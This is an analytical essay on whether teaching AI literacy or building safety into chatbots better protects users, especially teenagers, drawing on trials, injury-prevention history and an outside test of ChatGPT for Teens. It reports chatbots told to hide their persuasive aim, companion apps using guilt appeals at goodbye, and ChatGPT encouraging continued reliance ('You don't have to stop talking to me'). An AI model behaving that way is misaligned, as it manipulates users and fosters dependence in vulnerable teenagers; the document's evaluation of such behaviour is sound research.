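The language-model game had more encouraging results. After playing it, people met a chatbot that asked for a charitable donation, tried to get money out of them for no stated reason, or steered them towards a particular hotel. The game cut the odds of giving in by 42%, which means the share of people giving in fell by less than 42%. If half of people gave in without the game, about 37% would after playing it, a relative reduction of 27%. The margin of error runs from almost no benefit (49% giving in) to a very large one (26%).

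Some of that resistance is not protection, because refusing to give to charity counted as a success, just as refusing a swindler did. It is also unclear which part of the lesson worked. The game explained how developers train a model, but it also gave examples of manipulation and showed how chatbots use emotional appeals, so it may have worked mainly by alerting people to persuasion.

A larger experiment makes that explanation more plausible. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026), 1,500 British adults talked with a chatbot that argued for a policy. One group saw no label, a second saw a prominent notice that the content came from AI, and a third saw both the notice and the chatbot's instructions, including the order to hide its aim. Support for the policy rose by 12.6 points out of 100 without a label, 13.1 with the notice alone and 6.3 with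 the notice and instructions.

The AI notice failed even though 98% of the people who saw it remembered it. Almost everyone in the unlabelled group also realised they were talking to an AI, so the notice gave people no new information. The instructions did contain new information, but they protect people only if whoever runs the chatbot is honest about its purpose. Their effect may also weaken as people get used to such notices. Although the company displays these notices, they are closer to a user-side measure than to built-in safety, because they work only if users read them and become more careful.

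Reminders that a companion chatbot is not human face the same difficulty. Laestadius and Campos-Castillo argue in an opinion paper that people may confide in a chatbot because it is a machine and will not judge or tease them, as The Independent reports. The 14-year-old knows her chatbot is not a person, and that may be why she tells it things she would not tell a friend. The two researchers also fear that reminders could distress people who are already isolated, according to UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they're talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful*. Their paper is not a trial, and they call for research on how reminders affect emotional dependence, according to Michigan State University (2026).

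How a company presents a chatbot can affect even people who know what it is. In an experiment described in PsyPost's *Study finds users disclose more to AI chatbots introduced as human*, people revealed somewhat more to a chatbot introduced as human, even when they knew it was not. Removing humanlike features might therefore protect users more than reminding them that they are talking to a chatbot, though the experiment did not compare the two.

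None of the studies of the four lessons measured loneliness, attachment or any other aspect of wellbeing. The closest trial, *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025), tested chatbot use rather than teaching. It assigned people to chat with Replika, a popular companion chatbot, or to play word games. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) reports that the trial had 183 participants and that 21 days of daily chatting had no overall effect on loneliness or relationships compared with the word games. If that result is typical, a lesson for all users has little average harm to prevent, and researchers would need to test it with people who are more at risk.

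Lessons could at least prepare people for specific tricks. The same review describes an audit of six companion apps, five of which used emotional manipulation, such as guilt appeals, when users said goodbye. Someone who recognises a guilt appeal may find it easier to close the app, but may also stay anyway, just as people stay with friends who make them feel guilty.

### Why people who know more are a poor guide

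Surveys give confusing results about whether AI literacy protects people. Tully, Longoni and Appel (2025), in *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity*, used cross-country data and six further studies to show that people who know less about AI are typically keener to use it. These people seem more likely to find AI magical and to feel awe when it does something that appears to need human qualities. The link between low literacy and keenness to use AI is weaker for tasks that do not appear to need those qualities.

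People who know a lot about AI also differ from others in their schooling, work and age, which a lesson would not change. Teaching people about AI may therefore not put them off it, though Tully and colleagues do warn companies that demystifying AI could reduce its appeal. Being keen on AI is also not a harm. An enthusiastic user may check every answer, while someone who rarely asks a chatbot anything may still believe whatever it says.

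Fernandes, Villa and colleagues found that people using ChatGPT overestimated how well they had done, and that users who knew more about AI overestimated by a wider margin, according to Neuroscience News' *When Using AI, Users Fall for the Dunning-Kruger Trap in Reverse*. Teaching people about AI might make them overconfident, but frequent use could also produce both the knowledge and the confidence. If frequent use is the cause, a lesson about ChatGPT's mistakes could reduce overconfidence.

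The French study shows how misleading such correlations can be. Pupils' answers to a questionnaire about AI, including whether they knew ChatGPT's limits, were unrelated to their scores on the science problems (r = .01). A survey of these pupils would have suggested that what they thought they knew made no difference, although the taught pupils behaved differently and did slightly better.

### A hospital's phishing lessons

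Researchers tested the lessons about AI on attentive participants, with short follow-ups. Companies have spent much longer teaching staff about phishing, which is fraudulent email that tricks people into clicking a link. *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025) covers eight monthly rounds of fake phishing emails in 2023, involving 19,789 employees of UC San Diego Health, a Californian hospital system.

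The hospital randomly divided employees into five groups. In four of them, anyone who clicked the link immediately saw a training page, either plain or interactive, with advice that was either general or specific to that email. In the fifth group, anyone who clicked saw only an error message.

Trained employees clicked on the fake emails 1.7 percentage points less often, on average, than untrained employees. This difference is statistically reliable but small compared with the differences between emails. The least successful email was clicked by 1.8% of recipients, and one about vacation policy by 31%. On the vacation email, the trained groups did not do meaningfully better than the untrained group. By the end, 56% of employees had clicked at least once. The hospital's compulsory annual security course did not appear to help either, since employees who had just taken it clicked about as often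 as those who had taken it a year earlier.

One reason is that few people absorbed the lesson. Only employees who clicked saw the training page, and more than half of the visits lasted ten seconds or less. Employees completed the training in 24% of cases. Those who completed an interactive lesson were about 19% less likely to click later than others who were offered one, but people who finish lessons may be more careful anyway.

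Earlier laboratory studies, in which volunteers often spent several minutes on the material, found much larger benefits. The trials of AI lessons resemble those studies more than the hospital. A school can keep pupils in the room for two hours, so AI lessons may avoid the ten-second problem, but nobody has followed the pupils for eight months to see what they do at home.

### Why lessons wear off

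People forget what they learn in security courses. Ho and colleagues cite studies in which quiz scores rose after a course but returned to their old level within four to five months, or even one month. If a yearly lesson cuts successful persuasion by 27% at first, as in the example above, and the benefit shrinks steadily to nothing over five months, the average reduction over the year is only about 6% (0.27 × ½ × 5/12). Repeating the lesson every five months would raise the average to 13.5%.

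People forget more when threats are rare, because they get little practice. Half of the advice in the Estonian puzzles was wrong, so the pupils had good reason to check it. But someone whose chatbot gives 98 good answers in 100 would have to check about 50 answers to find one mistake. At two minutes per check, that would take about 100 minutes, and most people would rather spend the time on something else.

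The threats also change. A nurse who learns to distrust emails about passwords may still click a link in one about her holidays. Ayre and colleagues based their materials on what ChatGPT could do between late 2023 and May 2024, and they note that ChatGPT can now draw on real sources. A lesson that taught people to distrust chatbots because they cannot cite sources would no longer help, and might make an answer with citations look safer than it is.

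Finally, people usually have something else on their minds. A nurse opens her email to get through her work, not to look for fraud, and the 14-year-old opens the chatbot because she is upset. Even a good reason to concentrate may not protect them. The Next Web's *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident* describes an experiment with a chatbot that was usually wrong on the questions asked. Paying people for accuracy raised chatbot users' score from 9% to 16%, but people without the chatbot scored 27%.

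### The best case for teaching

The strongest argument for literacy is that someone who has learned to question chatbots can do so on any product, while a safeguard protects people only on the product it is built into. The French workshop offers some support, because pupils practised on other subjects and then applied the habit to science problems they had not seen. The language-model game also appeared to reduce persuasion in three different situations, although the groups were too small to confirm a benefit in each. Neither study tested whether a habit learned on homework carries over to a companion app, where the user wants comfort rather than a correct answer.

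Literacy can also help where no built-in safety exists. A scammer can run a chatbot without safeguards, and a political campaign can tell a chatbot to hide its purpose. The user's suspicion may then be the only protection left. The persuasion experiments support this argument best, since people who knew what the chatbot was trying to do changed their minds about half as much.

Schools could also reach children whose parents have little time or knowledge to guide them, a group that courses for parents often miss. Clerc and colleagues did not collect the data to show whether disadvantaged pupils benefited as much as others. In Australia, Ayre and colleagues deliberately recruited adults without degrees and found no sign that the materials worked less well for those with limited health literacy. That group had only about 100 people, though, so the study could easily have missed a moderate difference.

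Teaching also respects people's right to decide for themselves. If a company stopped its chatbot from answering any health question, someone who only wanted a medical term explained would lose out too. The Australian adults became warier of the risky questions and kept asking the harmless ones. The freedom to decide matters more for an adult, or for a 17-year-old who will soon be one, than for a nine-year-old.

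## When has safer design done better than instruction in other fields?

Injury researchers have long compared teaching people to be careful with changing the things that hurt them. They call a measure active if people must do something each time to protect themselves, and passive if it protects them without any action on their part. *Pedestrian Injury and Human Behaviour* counts teaching and the enforcement of traffic rules as active, and engineering, such as road changes that slow traffic, as passive. In AI, user-side measures are largely active and built-in safety is largely passive, but many measures combine the two. For example, a child-resistant cap protects a toddler who knows nothing about it, but only if an adult has closed the bottle.

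### Remove the hazard, guard against it, then warn

Engineers have turned a preference for passive protection into a rule. ISO 12100, a standard for machine design from the International Organization for Standardization, sets out three steps. Designers first try to remove the hazard, for example by making the gap between two moving parts too narrow for a finger. If they can't, they add a guard, such as a cover that stops the machine when opened. They use warnings, instructions and training only for the risk that remains. The EU's AI Act applies a similar order to high-risk AI systems.

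ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2003) uses this order because a safe design will probably stay safe, while guards can fail, people can get around them, and users may ignore instructions. The standard summarizes engineers' experience, so it gives no figure for how much better design is.

ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2025), a draft of the next edition, keeps the order and forbids designers to substitute training for the first two steps where those steps are practicable. The rule therefore does not help a designer who has no workable guard. The draft also requires designers to consider why people might bypass a guard, for example because it is hard to use or slows them down. A teenager whose chatbot refuses harmless questions has the same reason to look for a way around the filter.

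### Caps that toddlers struggle to open

Child-resistant packaging is the best-known success for design. US law has required it for most oral prescription medicines since 1974. Rodgers (1996), in *The safety effects of child-resistant packaging for oral prescription drugs*, examined deaths of American children under five from accidentally swallowing these medicines between 1964 and 1992. Rodgers estimated how many would have died without the requirement, allowing for changes in medicine use and the long-term improvement in child safety.

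Child-resistant packaging was associated with 1.40 fewer deaths a year per million children, or about 460 fewer deaths by 1992. This is a reduction of about 45%, with a margin of error of roughly 27% to 63%. CPSC's *Child Resistant Packaging Saves Lives*, a notice from the US product safety regulator, puts the total at about 700 children when aspirin is included.

Rodgers had no comparison group of children without the caps, so something else that changed in the mid-1970s could explain part of the fall. The study also did not compare caps with lessons for parents. *Prevention of unintentional injuries in children under five years*, a 2008 World Health Organization report, rated packaging laws as effective and locking medicines away as promising, but found too little evidence to judge whether teaching children to avoid poisons works.

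The caps are far from perfect, and the law does not require them to be. *Chasing red herrings* explains that the packaging must be significantly difficult for children under five to open within a reasonable time, but that some children may still manage it. Adults also undo the protection. In a set of poisoning incidents described by CDC, the US public health agency, someone had not closed the cap properly in 18% of cases and had moved the medicine to another container in 25%.

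More than half of child poisonings involve substances kept in packaging that meets the standard for child resistance, according to *Paediatric poisoning fatalities*. The share could be this high even if child-resistant caps worked very well. Suppose 90% of medicines have such a cap and it cuts the risk of poisoning by 80%. The capped medicines would still account for 64% of the poisonings because there are so many of them (0.90 × 0.20 = 0.18, compared with 0.10 from the rest).

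### Driving lessons

Driver education is the clearest case of instruction working less well than hoped. Cochrane's *School based driver education leads to early licensing* reviewed three randomised trials from the early 1980s, with 17,965 students, and found no evidence that lessons at school reduced crashes.

| Trial | Had a crash, with driver education | Had a crash, without |
|---|---|---|
| Australia | 42% | 42% |
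| United States | 27.5% | 26.7% |
| New Zealand | 16% | 14.5% |

The differences are small enough to be due to chance, but the lessons could have done harm by putting teenagers on the road sooner. Even if a course makes each mile slightly safer, it can lead to more crashes if its students drive many more miles. In New Zealand, young men who took the course got their licence after 111 days, compared with 300 days for those who didn't. For young women, the figures were 105 and 415 days.

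Lessons for people who already have a licence do little better. Cochrane's *Strong evidence that advanced and remedial driver education does not reduce road crashes* combined 15 trials that counted crashes and found 2% fewer among trained drivers, with a margin of error from 4% fewer to 1% more. Even the 2% may be too favourable, because many of the trials were poor and there were signs that disappointing results had gone unpublished.

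Akbari, Lankarani and colleagues (2021), in *Is driver education contributing towards road safety?*, examined seven systematic reviews and found that driver education improved knowledge and driving performance but not crash or injury outcomes. There was a similar gap between what children thought and what they did when adults commented on violent television.

Newer research is more favourable to training, but it cannot separate the effect of training from that of other rules. In Ohio, anyone who wants a licence before 18 must have 24 hours of classes, eight hours with a professional instructor and 50 hours of practice. People who wait until 18 can skip all of this. *Licensing Examination and Crash Outcomes Postlicensure in Young Drivers* (Walshe, Romer and colleagues, 2022) found that drivers who got their licence at 16 had 27% fewer crashes in their first two months than those who got it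 at 18, after allowing for neighbourhood income, test results and time with a learner's permit.

The 16-year-olds also faced limits on driving at night and carrying passengers, which the 18-year-olds did not. The 18-year-olds were also a comparison group with a high crash rate. New drivers aged 21 to 24 had 35% fewer crashes than the 18-year-olds over the same two months, though almost none of them had taken the training. They were older, but skipping the course does not by itself explain why 18-year-olds crash so much.

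*Effect of Drivers Education on Traffic Safety* (Dong, Wu and colleagues, 2025) has the same problem. It found about 70% lower odds of a severe crash among Ohio drivers who had completed the training, but the two groups again differed in age and restrictions, and fewer than 100 of the 133,273 drivers had such a crash.

Driver training may reduce crashes briefly. Walshe and colleagues cite a 2011 reanalysis of a trial in DeKalb County, Georgia, in which trained drivers had 13% fewer crashes in the first six months but no lasting benefit after one or two years. The first months are the most dangerous for a new driver, so even a short-lived benefit could be worth having.

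Limiting when and with whom teenagers drive has better support. Under graduated licensing, they first drive with an adult, then alone but not at night or with young passengers. *Interventions to Prevent Unintentional Injuries Among Adolescents* combined five studies and found 19% fewer road accidents, although it rated the evidence as low quality. Teenagers can break these limits, because they are rules rather than features of the car. But the limits keep new drivers out of the riskiest conditions instead of relying on their judgement in those conditions.

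### Putting babies on their backs

The strongest case for instruction comes from infant sleep. In 1992 American paediatricians began advising parents not to put babies to sleep on their stomachs, and the national Back to Sleep campaign began in 1994. The share of American babies sleeping on their backs rose from 17% in 1993 to 72% in 2007, according to *International time trends in sudden unexpected infant death, 1969–2012*. *Using surveillance data to inform a SUID reduction strategy in Massachusetts* reports that the rate of sudden infant death syndrome, the unexplained death of a baby under one, fell by 53% between 1992 and 2001.

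Some of that fall occurred because doctors increasingly attributed similar deaths to other causes, such as suffocation. The rate for all sudden unexpected infant deaths is therefore a more reliable measure. *Using Social Vulnerability Indices to Predict Priority Areas for Prevention* gives both rates per 100,000 births.

| | 1990 | 2010 | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sudden infant death syndrome | 130 | 52 | 60% |
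| All sudden unexpected infant deaths | 155 | 90 | 42% |

The syndrome's rate fell by 78 deaths per 100,000 births and the total by only 65, which suggests that relabelling accounts for about a sixth of the apparent improvement. Even so, the total fell by 42%, about the same percentage as Rodgers found for child-resistant packaging. With roughly four million American births a year, 65 fewer deaths per 100,000 comes to about 2,600 a year, far more than the average of about 24 a year that the packaging of prescription medicines prevented.

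The campaign may not explain the whole fall in deaths. *A Reassessment of the SIDS Back to Sleep Campaign* (Pelligra, Doman and Leisman, 2005) objects that the evidence for the campaign is mainly that stomach sleeping and reported deaths fell together, and it questions the death statistics. Other risks to babies may also have changed over the same years. But deaths fell in many other countries around the time of similar campaigns, which makes coincidence less likely. For the change in sleeping position to explain the whole fall, back sleeping would have to cut a baby's risk by about two-thirds, which is plausible. If the true effect is smaller, something else contributed.

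Both back sleeping and the rate of sudden infant death syndrome levelled off in the United States after 2001. About 3,400 American babies still die suddenly and unexpectedly each year, and *Community partnership approaches to safe sleep (CPASS) program evaluation* reports that 98.5% of the deaths with complete records happened in an unsafe sleeping place. The current advice is much more demanding than the original message, as parents are now also advised to use a firm surface, keep soft objects out of the cot and avoid sharing a bed. Avoiding bed sharing is difficult for a family without a spare cot or for an exhausted mother feeding a baby at 4 a.m.

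The remaining deaths are very unevenly distributed. *Modifiable sleep-related risk factors in infant deaths in Cook County, Illinois* reports that the American rate in 2016 was 197 per 100,000 births among American Indian and Alaska Native babies, 177 among Black babies, 85 among White babies and 52 among Hispanic babies. The low rate among Hispanic babies means the pattern is not simply one of disadvantage. *Methodology and recruitment for a randomised controlled trial* reports that the rate in New Zealand between 2003 and 2007 was 2.34 per 1,000 among Māori babies and 0.52 among babies of European descent. The trial it describes tests the wahakura, a woven flax basket that gives a baby a separate space in the parents' bed. The basket is a design solution for families whom the advice against bed-sharing had not reached or did not suit.

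These figures show that gaps remained, but not that the campaigns widened them. *Sudden Infant Death Syndrome Mortality Trends and Socioeconomic Inequalities Worldwide* compared countries over a longer period and found that the absolute gap in death rates between less and more developed countries shrank by about 60% between 1991 and 2021. But deaths also became more concentrated in less developed countries, although the margins of error are wide enough that this could be chance.

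### When is telling people enough?

Three differences probably explain why advice worked for infant sleep but not for driving. Parents had to change one simple act, which soon becomes a habit, while driving safely takes hundreds of small judgements on every trip. Back sleeping also had a large benefit that was easy to explain, because it made a baby less likely to die. And parents had little reason to resist the advice, whereas a 17-year-old may enjoy speed, want to impress friends or be late for work.

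Advice about chatbots rarely meets all three conditions. Keeping phones out of the bedroom at night is one simple act, but a 14-year-old who chats at 2 a.m. has a strong reason to resist it, and nobody has measured how much harm it would prevent. Checking what the chatbot tells her is more like driving, because she has to judge each new answer and will usually find nothing wrong. A narrower lesson, such as never sending a chatbot a nude photo of yourself, might do better.

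Instruction can also work by getting people to install something. Cochrane's *Home safety education and providing safety equipment for injury prevention* covers 98 studies of programmes that taught families about dangers at home and sometimes supplied safety equipment. Families who took part had 81% higher odds of having a working smoke alarm and 61% higher odds of having a fitted stair gate. A fitted alarm needs little further attention, so one good lesson can protect a child for years. Switching on a chatbot's parental controls is similar, provided that they stay on.

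The evidence on injuries is weaker. Programmes delivered in the home were associated with 25% fewer injuries, but across all programmes the reduction was 11% and could have been due to chance. There was no good evidence that the programmes reduced burns or poisonings. Fitting a device does not always help either. According to *20 Years of Research on Socioeconomic Inequality and Children's—Unintentional Injuries*, British schemes to install alarms in poor areas did not reduce injuries, even when the alarms were subsidised.

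### How a helpful measure can widen a gap

Some public health measures widen a gap in health because they help better-off people more, which researchers call intervention-generated inequality. White, Adams and Heywood (2009), in *How and why do interventions that increase health overall widen inequalities*, argue that inequality can enter at every stage of planning and delivery, and that one cause may be reliance on people choosing to change their behaviour. Lorenc, Petticrew and colleagues (2013), in *What types of interventions generate inequalities?*, write that a gap can open in access to the measure, uptake, adherence and how well the measure works for those who adhere.

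Small gaps at each of these stages multiply. If better-off families do 80% as well as possible at all four stages and poorer families do 70% as well, better-off families get 41% of the possible protection (0.80⁴) and poorer families get 24% (0.70⁴). The better-off families are then 1.7 times as well protected. A passive measure removes most of the stages, so there are fewer places for a gap to open. Better-off parents already tend to talk with their children more about media, so a campaign that tells all parents to talk more could also give better-off families more protection.

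Adams and colleagues later extended the argument to diet. They maintain that measures requiring little of individuals are probably the most effective and the fairest, yet governments tend to favour those that require a lot.

The evidence fits this theory only loosely. Lorenc and colleagues collected 12 systematic reviews that compared effects between social groups, with these results among others:

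| Measure | Gap between social groups | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Media campaigns against smoking | Widened | 18 studies |
| Bans on smoking at work | Widened | 6 studies |
| Higher tobacco prices | Narrowed by income and occupation, widened by education | At least 5 studies |
| Health warnings on tobacco | No difference | 2 studies |
| Free folic acid supplements | Narrowed | 1 study |
| Home safety education | No difference in 13 analyses, narrowed in 3 | Number of studies unclear |

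Home safety education is the main exception in favour of instruction. Lorenc and colleagues suggest that free equipment may explain why some programmes narrowed the gap. The later Cochrane review also found no consistent sign that such programmes worked less well for children at greater risk of injury. Targeting helped a national folic acid campaign, which had widened the gap until its organisers added a part aimed at disadvantaged women.

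Smoking bans are the main exception on the other side, since an employer imposes them on everyone. But they are only partly passive. A ban protects other people from smoke without any effort from them, but a smoker still has to cut down, and may smoke more at home instead. Dental programmes show the same mixture. In *Caries Preventive Interventions and Oral Health Inequalities*, adding fluoride to drinking water narrowed the gap in tooth decay, and a programme that combined fluoride with education and toothbrushing widened it. But daily toothbrushing supervised by nursery staff narrowed the gap, even though it requires action every day, perhaps because the staff made sure every child brushed.

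Lorenc and colleagues call their conclusion tentative, and other reviews give good reason for caution. *The effects of public health policies on health inequalities in high-income countries* examined 29 reviews and found policies that reduced inequality, policies that increased it and policies that made no difference. *Socio‐economic inequalities in the effectiveness of workplace health promotion programmes* notes that most studies in several earlier reviews found no difference between social groups. According to *Socioeconomic gradients in the effects of universal school-based health behaviour interventions*, only about one in five evaluations of school health programmes tested for effects on inequality, and evaluations of education-only programmes seemed the least likely to do so. The belief that education widens gaps is plausible, but researchers have tested it less than its popularity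 suggests.

### Is a chatbot like a bottle of pills?

Arguments for safer chatbots often cite medicine bottles, but the comparison is weakened by how much chatbots change. A bottle's contents are equally dangerous every time a child opens it, whereas a chatbot writes something new in each conversation and a company can change how it behaves overnight. A safety feature that worked in March may not work in June, even if nobody has changed the settings. The draft of ISO 12100 begins to address this problem for machines by adding sections on remote software updates and listing unintended changes in an AI system's behaviour as possible malfunctions.

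The child being protected is also different. Unlike a two-year-old who can't open a medicine bottle, a 14-year-old who finds one chatbot too restrictive can switch to another in a minute or ask a friend how to get around the limits, so delaying a determined teenager is not enough.

The largest difference between a child-resistant cap and a chatbot is that a toddler loses nothing when the cap stays shut, while removing the hazard from a chatbot may also remove what a teenager values in it. Character.AI's ban on open-ended conversation for users under 18 removed the risk of a harmful conversation on that service, along with the comfort that some teenagers found there. Under ISO's order of preference, designers must consider whether the machine can still do its job, but safety comes first. That makes sense for a saw that could cut off a hand, but less sense for a chat that might make one teenager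 more dependent and help another through a bad night.

Driving is the closer comparison because teenagers gain a great deal from it, learn by doing it and are in most danger at the start. Graduated licensing lets new drivers practise while keeping them out of the worst conditions. A chatbot company could similarly give a 13-year-old help with homework but no romantic role-play, and relax the limits with age. Both approaches require knowing a person's age, which is much easier to check at a licensing office than on an app.

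Researchers would struggle to repeat Rodgers's analysis for chatbots. Rodgers could count deaths from medicines over 29 years and see what happened when the law changed. There is no comparable record of teenagers whom a chatbot has made lonelier, more dependent or more likely to hurt themselves, so a protective default could fail for years without anyone seeing it in the statistics.

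## How well do the protections built into chatbots work for teenagers?

A company can quickly change how its chatbot treats teenagers, without parents having to read a guide or open a menu. This is an advantage over education only if the protections work. The most detailed outside test so far is of ChatGPT, the chatbot that children in the United States seem to use most.

On 18 August 2026 OpenAI launched a version of ChatGPT for users aged 13 to 17. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) describes it as having stronger protections that are on by default. It uses the same app and models as regular ChatGPT, with added instructions, filters and reminders that apply when a user gives a teenager's age or the system estimates that the user is under 18.

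### Which protections need a parent?

| Protection | What it does | Who has to act |
|---|---|---|
| Trained refusals | The model declines some requests, such as sexual roleplay | Nobody |
| Teen rules | Written rules set out how the model should treat under-18s | Nobody |
| Classifiers | Separate programs flag risky messages | Nobody |
| Age prediction | The system looks for teenagers who registered as adults | Nobody |
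| Break reminders | A message suggests stopping for a while | The teenager, who can ignore it |
| Quiet Hours | ChatGPT shuts down at set times | A parent or teenager, who must schedule them |
| Safety alerts | A parent hears about a serious concern | A parent and teenager, who must link accounts |

Developers train models to refuse certain requests. OpenAI's rules for teenage users are part of its Model Spec, a public document on how its models should behave. According to OpenAI, these rules forbid ChatGPT to talk romantically with teenagers, make them emotionally reliant on it or suggest that it has feelings. The rules protect teenagers only if training and instructions make the model follow them.

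A classifier is a program that sorts text into categories, such as "possible self-harm" and "no concern". It can trigger a block or pass a conversation to a human reviewer.

Some of these protections used to depend on parents. When OpenAI introduced parental controls in September 2025, linking a parent's account to a teenager's added limits on graphic content and roleplay. Axios' *OpenAI is building a ChatGPT for teens* (2025) noted that the plan left much of the responsibility to parents. By January 2026, according to OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026), similar limits applied automatically to users who gave an age under 18 or whom its system classified as minors.

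Quiet Hours, by contrast, are off until someone schedules them, according to OpenAI's *Managing parental controls in ChatGPT*. The 14-year-old can therefore still open ChatGPT at 2 a.m. unless she or a parent has already scheduled Quiet Hours for that time.

### Crisis replies before and after the launch

Common Sense Media, an American group that campaigns on children and technology, tested ChatGPT before and after the launch. Its research arm, the Youth AI Safety Institute, published the results in October 2026 in an assessment called *ChatGPT for Teens*. Testers posing as teenagers sent more than 4,000 prompts, about half between 13 July and 17 August and the rest between 25 August and 28 September. They used the same prompts and the same kinds of account in both periods.

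Of the prompts, 390 were about mental health. Three child and adolescent psychiatrists decided in advance that 201 of these should be answered with a crisis resource, meaning a hotline, a particular kind of professional or general medical help.

| Replies to the 201 prompts | Before launch | After launch |
|---|---|---|
| Named a crisis hotline | 33% | 23% |
| Referred the teenager to a specific professional | 68% | 58% |
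| Pointed to general medical help | 46% | 37% |
| Did at least one of these | 77% | 74% |
| Encouraged talking to a trusted adult | 87% | 94% |
| Used urgent language, such as "right now" | 88% | 78% |

Before the launch, ChatGPT missed 23% of the referrals that the psychiatrists wanted, and afterward it missed 26%. The difference is about six replies, which could easily be chance, so this problem seems roughly unchanged in the new version. The ten-point fall in hotlines is less likely to be chance.

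Most replies that missed a referral still advised seeking help. The institute did not count a trusted adult as a crisis resource, but 94% of the later replies recommended turning to one, so at most 6% recommended neither a trusted adult nor a crisis resource. A hotline still matters a great deal to a teenager who has no trusted adult, or whose trusted adults are asleep.

Results also varied by subject. For suicide and self-harm, 88% of replies offered some resource in both periods, but the share naming a hotline fell from 88% to 77%. That share fell from 63% to 3% for depression and rose from 4% to 58% for substance use. The institute set its own standard that at least 95% of replies should offer a resource when the danger is severe. This is demanding, though few parents would want a lower standard for suicide. ChatGPT fell short of the 95% standard on suicide and self-harm, disordered eating,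 and psychosis and mania.

The clinical reviewers judged much of ChatGPT's advice sound, and ChatGPT generally did not give self-harm methods or help anyone hide self-harm. It refused every explicit request for romantic or sexual roleplay in both periods, although it sometimes played the role of a partner in less explicit exchanges.

The replies also became about half as long but harder to read, rising on matched prompts from roughly an eighth-grade reading level to nearly a tenth-grade one. Before the launch, almost all replies to the crisis prompts contained a question, often about whether the teenager was in immediate danger. Afterwards only 13% did. Doctors ask about immediate danger because the answer may show that a patient needs an ambulance rather than an appointment that week.

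More referrals are not always better. ChatGPT gave a crisis resource in reply to 27 of 30 prompts about attention deficit hyperactivity disorder, though the psychiatrists thought none of them needed one. Someone who sees a hotline number every time she asks about concentration may no longer notice it when she needs it.

OpenAI disputes the finding on referrals. Fried (2026), in *ChatGPT for Teens isn't safe enough, Common Sense says*, reports the company's reply that more hotline resources appeared for under-18 users over the period, according to its own larger-scale data. Both claims could be true if OpenAI is counting the number of times hotlines were displayed. Suppose conversations needing a hotline rose from 10,000 to 15,000 as the school year began, while the share that got one fell from 33% to 25%. The number of hotlines displayed would still rise, from 3,300 to 3,750. OpenAI could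 settle the matter by publishing the share of such conversations in which ChatGPT displayed a hotline.

### A chatbot that still talks like a friend

The 14-year-old's main risk is that she slowly stops confiding in anyone else, and the new rules against encouraging dependence should help her most. The institute tested them with 168 prompts on subjects such as friendship and crushes, using accounts registered to a 13-year-old and a 17-year-old. In most cases the replies did the same things after the launch as before, and some were nearly identical.

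ChatGPT reliably recommended a trusted adult when a tester described danger from another person, such as a stranger online. It rarely did so when the worry was the teenager's attachment to ChatGPT. When a tester said friends thought she talked to it too much, it acknowledged their concern but added, "You don't have to stop talking to me." When a tester asked to talk all night, it agreed, but mentioned that sleep is important.

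Break reminders appeared twice across nearly 2,000 prompts, both times in a single chat of more than 150 messages. They seem to depend on the length of one chat rather than on time spent in the app, so a girl who talks to ChatGPT for 20 minutes every night for two months might never see one.

The homework protections were also easy to decline. ChatGPT's Study mode guides pupils through a problem. In test runs with that mode off, reminders to use it appeared 91% of the time, but ChatGPT completed the assignment in all 80 runs. Testers could also leave the Study Hours that a parent had scheduled. Fried reports that OpenAI deliberately made Study Hours flexible after consulting teenagers and education experts. That is defensible for a study aid if parents understand that their children can opt out.

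### When does an alert reach a parent?

Parents whose accounts are linked to their teenager's can receive a safety alert from OpenAI by email, text message or phone notification. Software first flags a conversation, and trained staff then review serious concerns about self-harm or disordered eating before OpenAI contacts the parent. The parent gets a brief description of the concern but no transcript.

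The institute created more than a dozen new accounts, linked each to a parent's account, and had testers play four teenagers in crisis. The conversations lasted from under five minutes to an hour. All of them contained explicit statements of danger, but none produced an alert.

Its longer tests did produce alerts. Before the launch, testers sent 990 prompts from one linked account over several weeks, and two alerts arrived, three hours and three days after the first crisis-level message. After the launch, 450 prompts from another account produced two alerts, each within an hour of testing on that subject. These later alerts did not give the time of the conversation, and no more arrived as testing continued.

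ABC News' *Some guardrails on ChatGPT for Teens don't work as promised* (2026) includes OpenAI's reply that most of the testing "may have begun and concluded before activation of parental controls was complete". OpenAI told the institute that accounts must be linked for about three hours before alerts can be sent, and then added this information to its help page. The institute answered that some of its accounts had been linked for more than three hours and others had not.

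It did not say how many had, but the result would be informative even if only three accounts could trigger an alert. A system that caught 80% of such cases would miss all three less than 1% of the time (0.20 × 0.20 × 0.20 = 0.008), assuming the misses were independent. However, two of the four characters had eating disorders, and alerts on that subject only began on 10 September, so any conversation those two had before then could not have triggered one.

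The evidence doesn't establish the institute's conclusion that alerts depend on an account's history rather than on how serious a message is. The accounts that produced alerts had a long history of troubling conversations, but they had presumably also been linked for longer, and testers had given them hundreds of chances to set off an alert. A better test would link new accounts, leave them for a few days and then send a single explicit message from each.

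An alert system also has to avoid frightening thousands of parents needlessly. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a million teenagers have linked accounts and 1,000 of them are in serious danger in a given week. A classifier that catches 90% of those in danger and wrongly flags 1% of the rest would flag 900 teenagers correctly and 9,990 wrongly. Human reviewers can remove most of the false alarms, but they take time and will sometimes dismiss a genuine alert. OpenAI said in 2025 that it would rather raise some false alarms than stay silent.

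Faster alerts are possible. In the institute's tests of mental health apps for teenagers, similar statements led to a phone call to a parent within 15 minutes. These apps have far fewer conversations to check, and most of their users are presumably there because something is wrong.

An alert can also go to the wrong person. One of the four test characters has lost her mother and lives with an abusive father, who is presumably the linked parent. The institute counts her missing alert as a failure like the others, although an alert might have put her in more danger. A hotline number in the chat would have been safer for her. It would also reach teenagers who have no linked parent, probably the great majority if account linking is as rare on ChatGPT as on Snapchat.

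### What testers posing as teenagers cannot show

The comparison before and after August measures only what the launch changed, because the earlier test accounts also belonged to declared teenagers and so already had age-based limits. To estimate the full effect of ChatGPT's protections, testers would have to send the same prompts from accounts with no teen protections. OpenAI may also have changed the underlying model between July and September, which could account for some of the differences in either direction.

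The institute did not calculate how often its scorers agreed, and it sent all the prompts from the San Francisco Bay Area. Testers might also use one account to discuss a dozen conditions in a few weeks, which hardly any real teenager would do.

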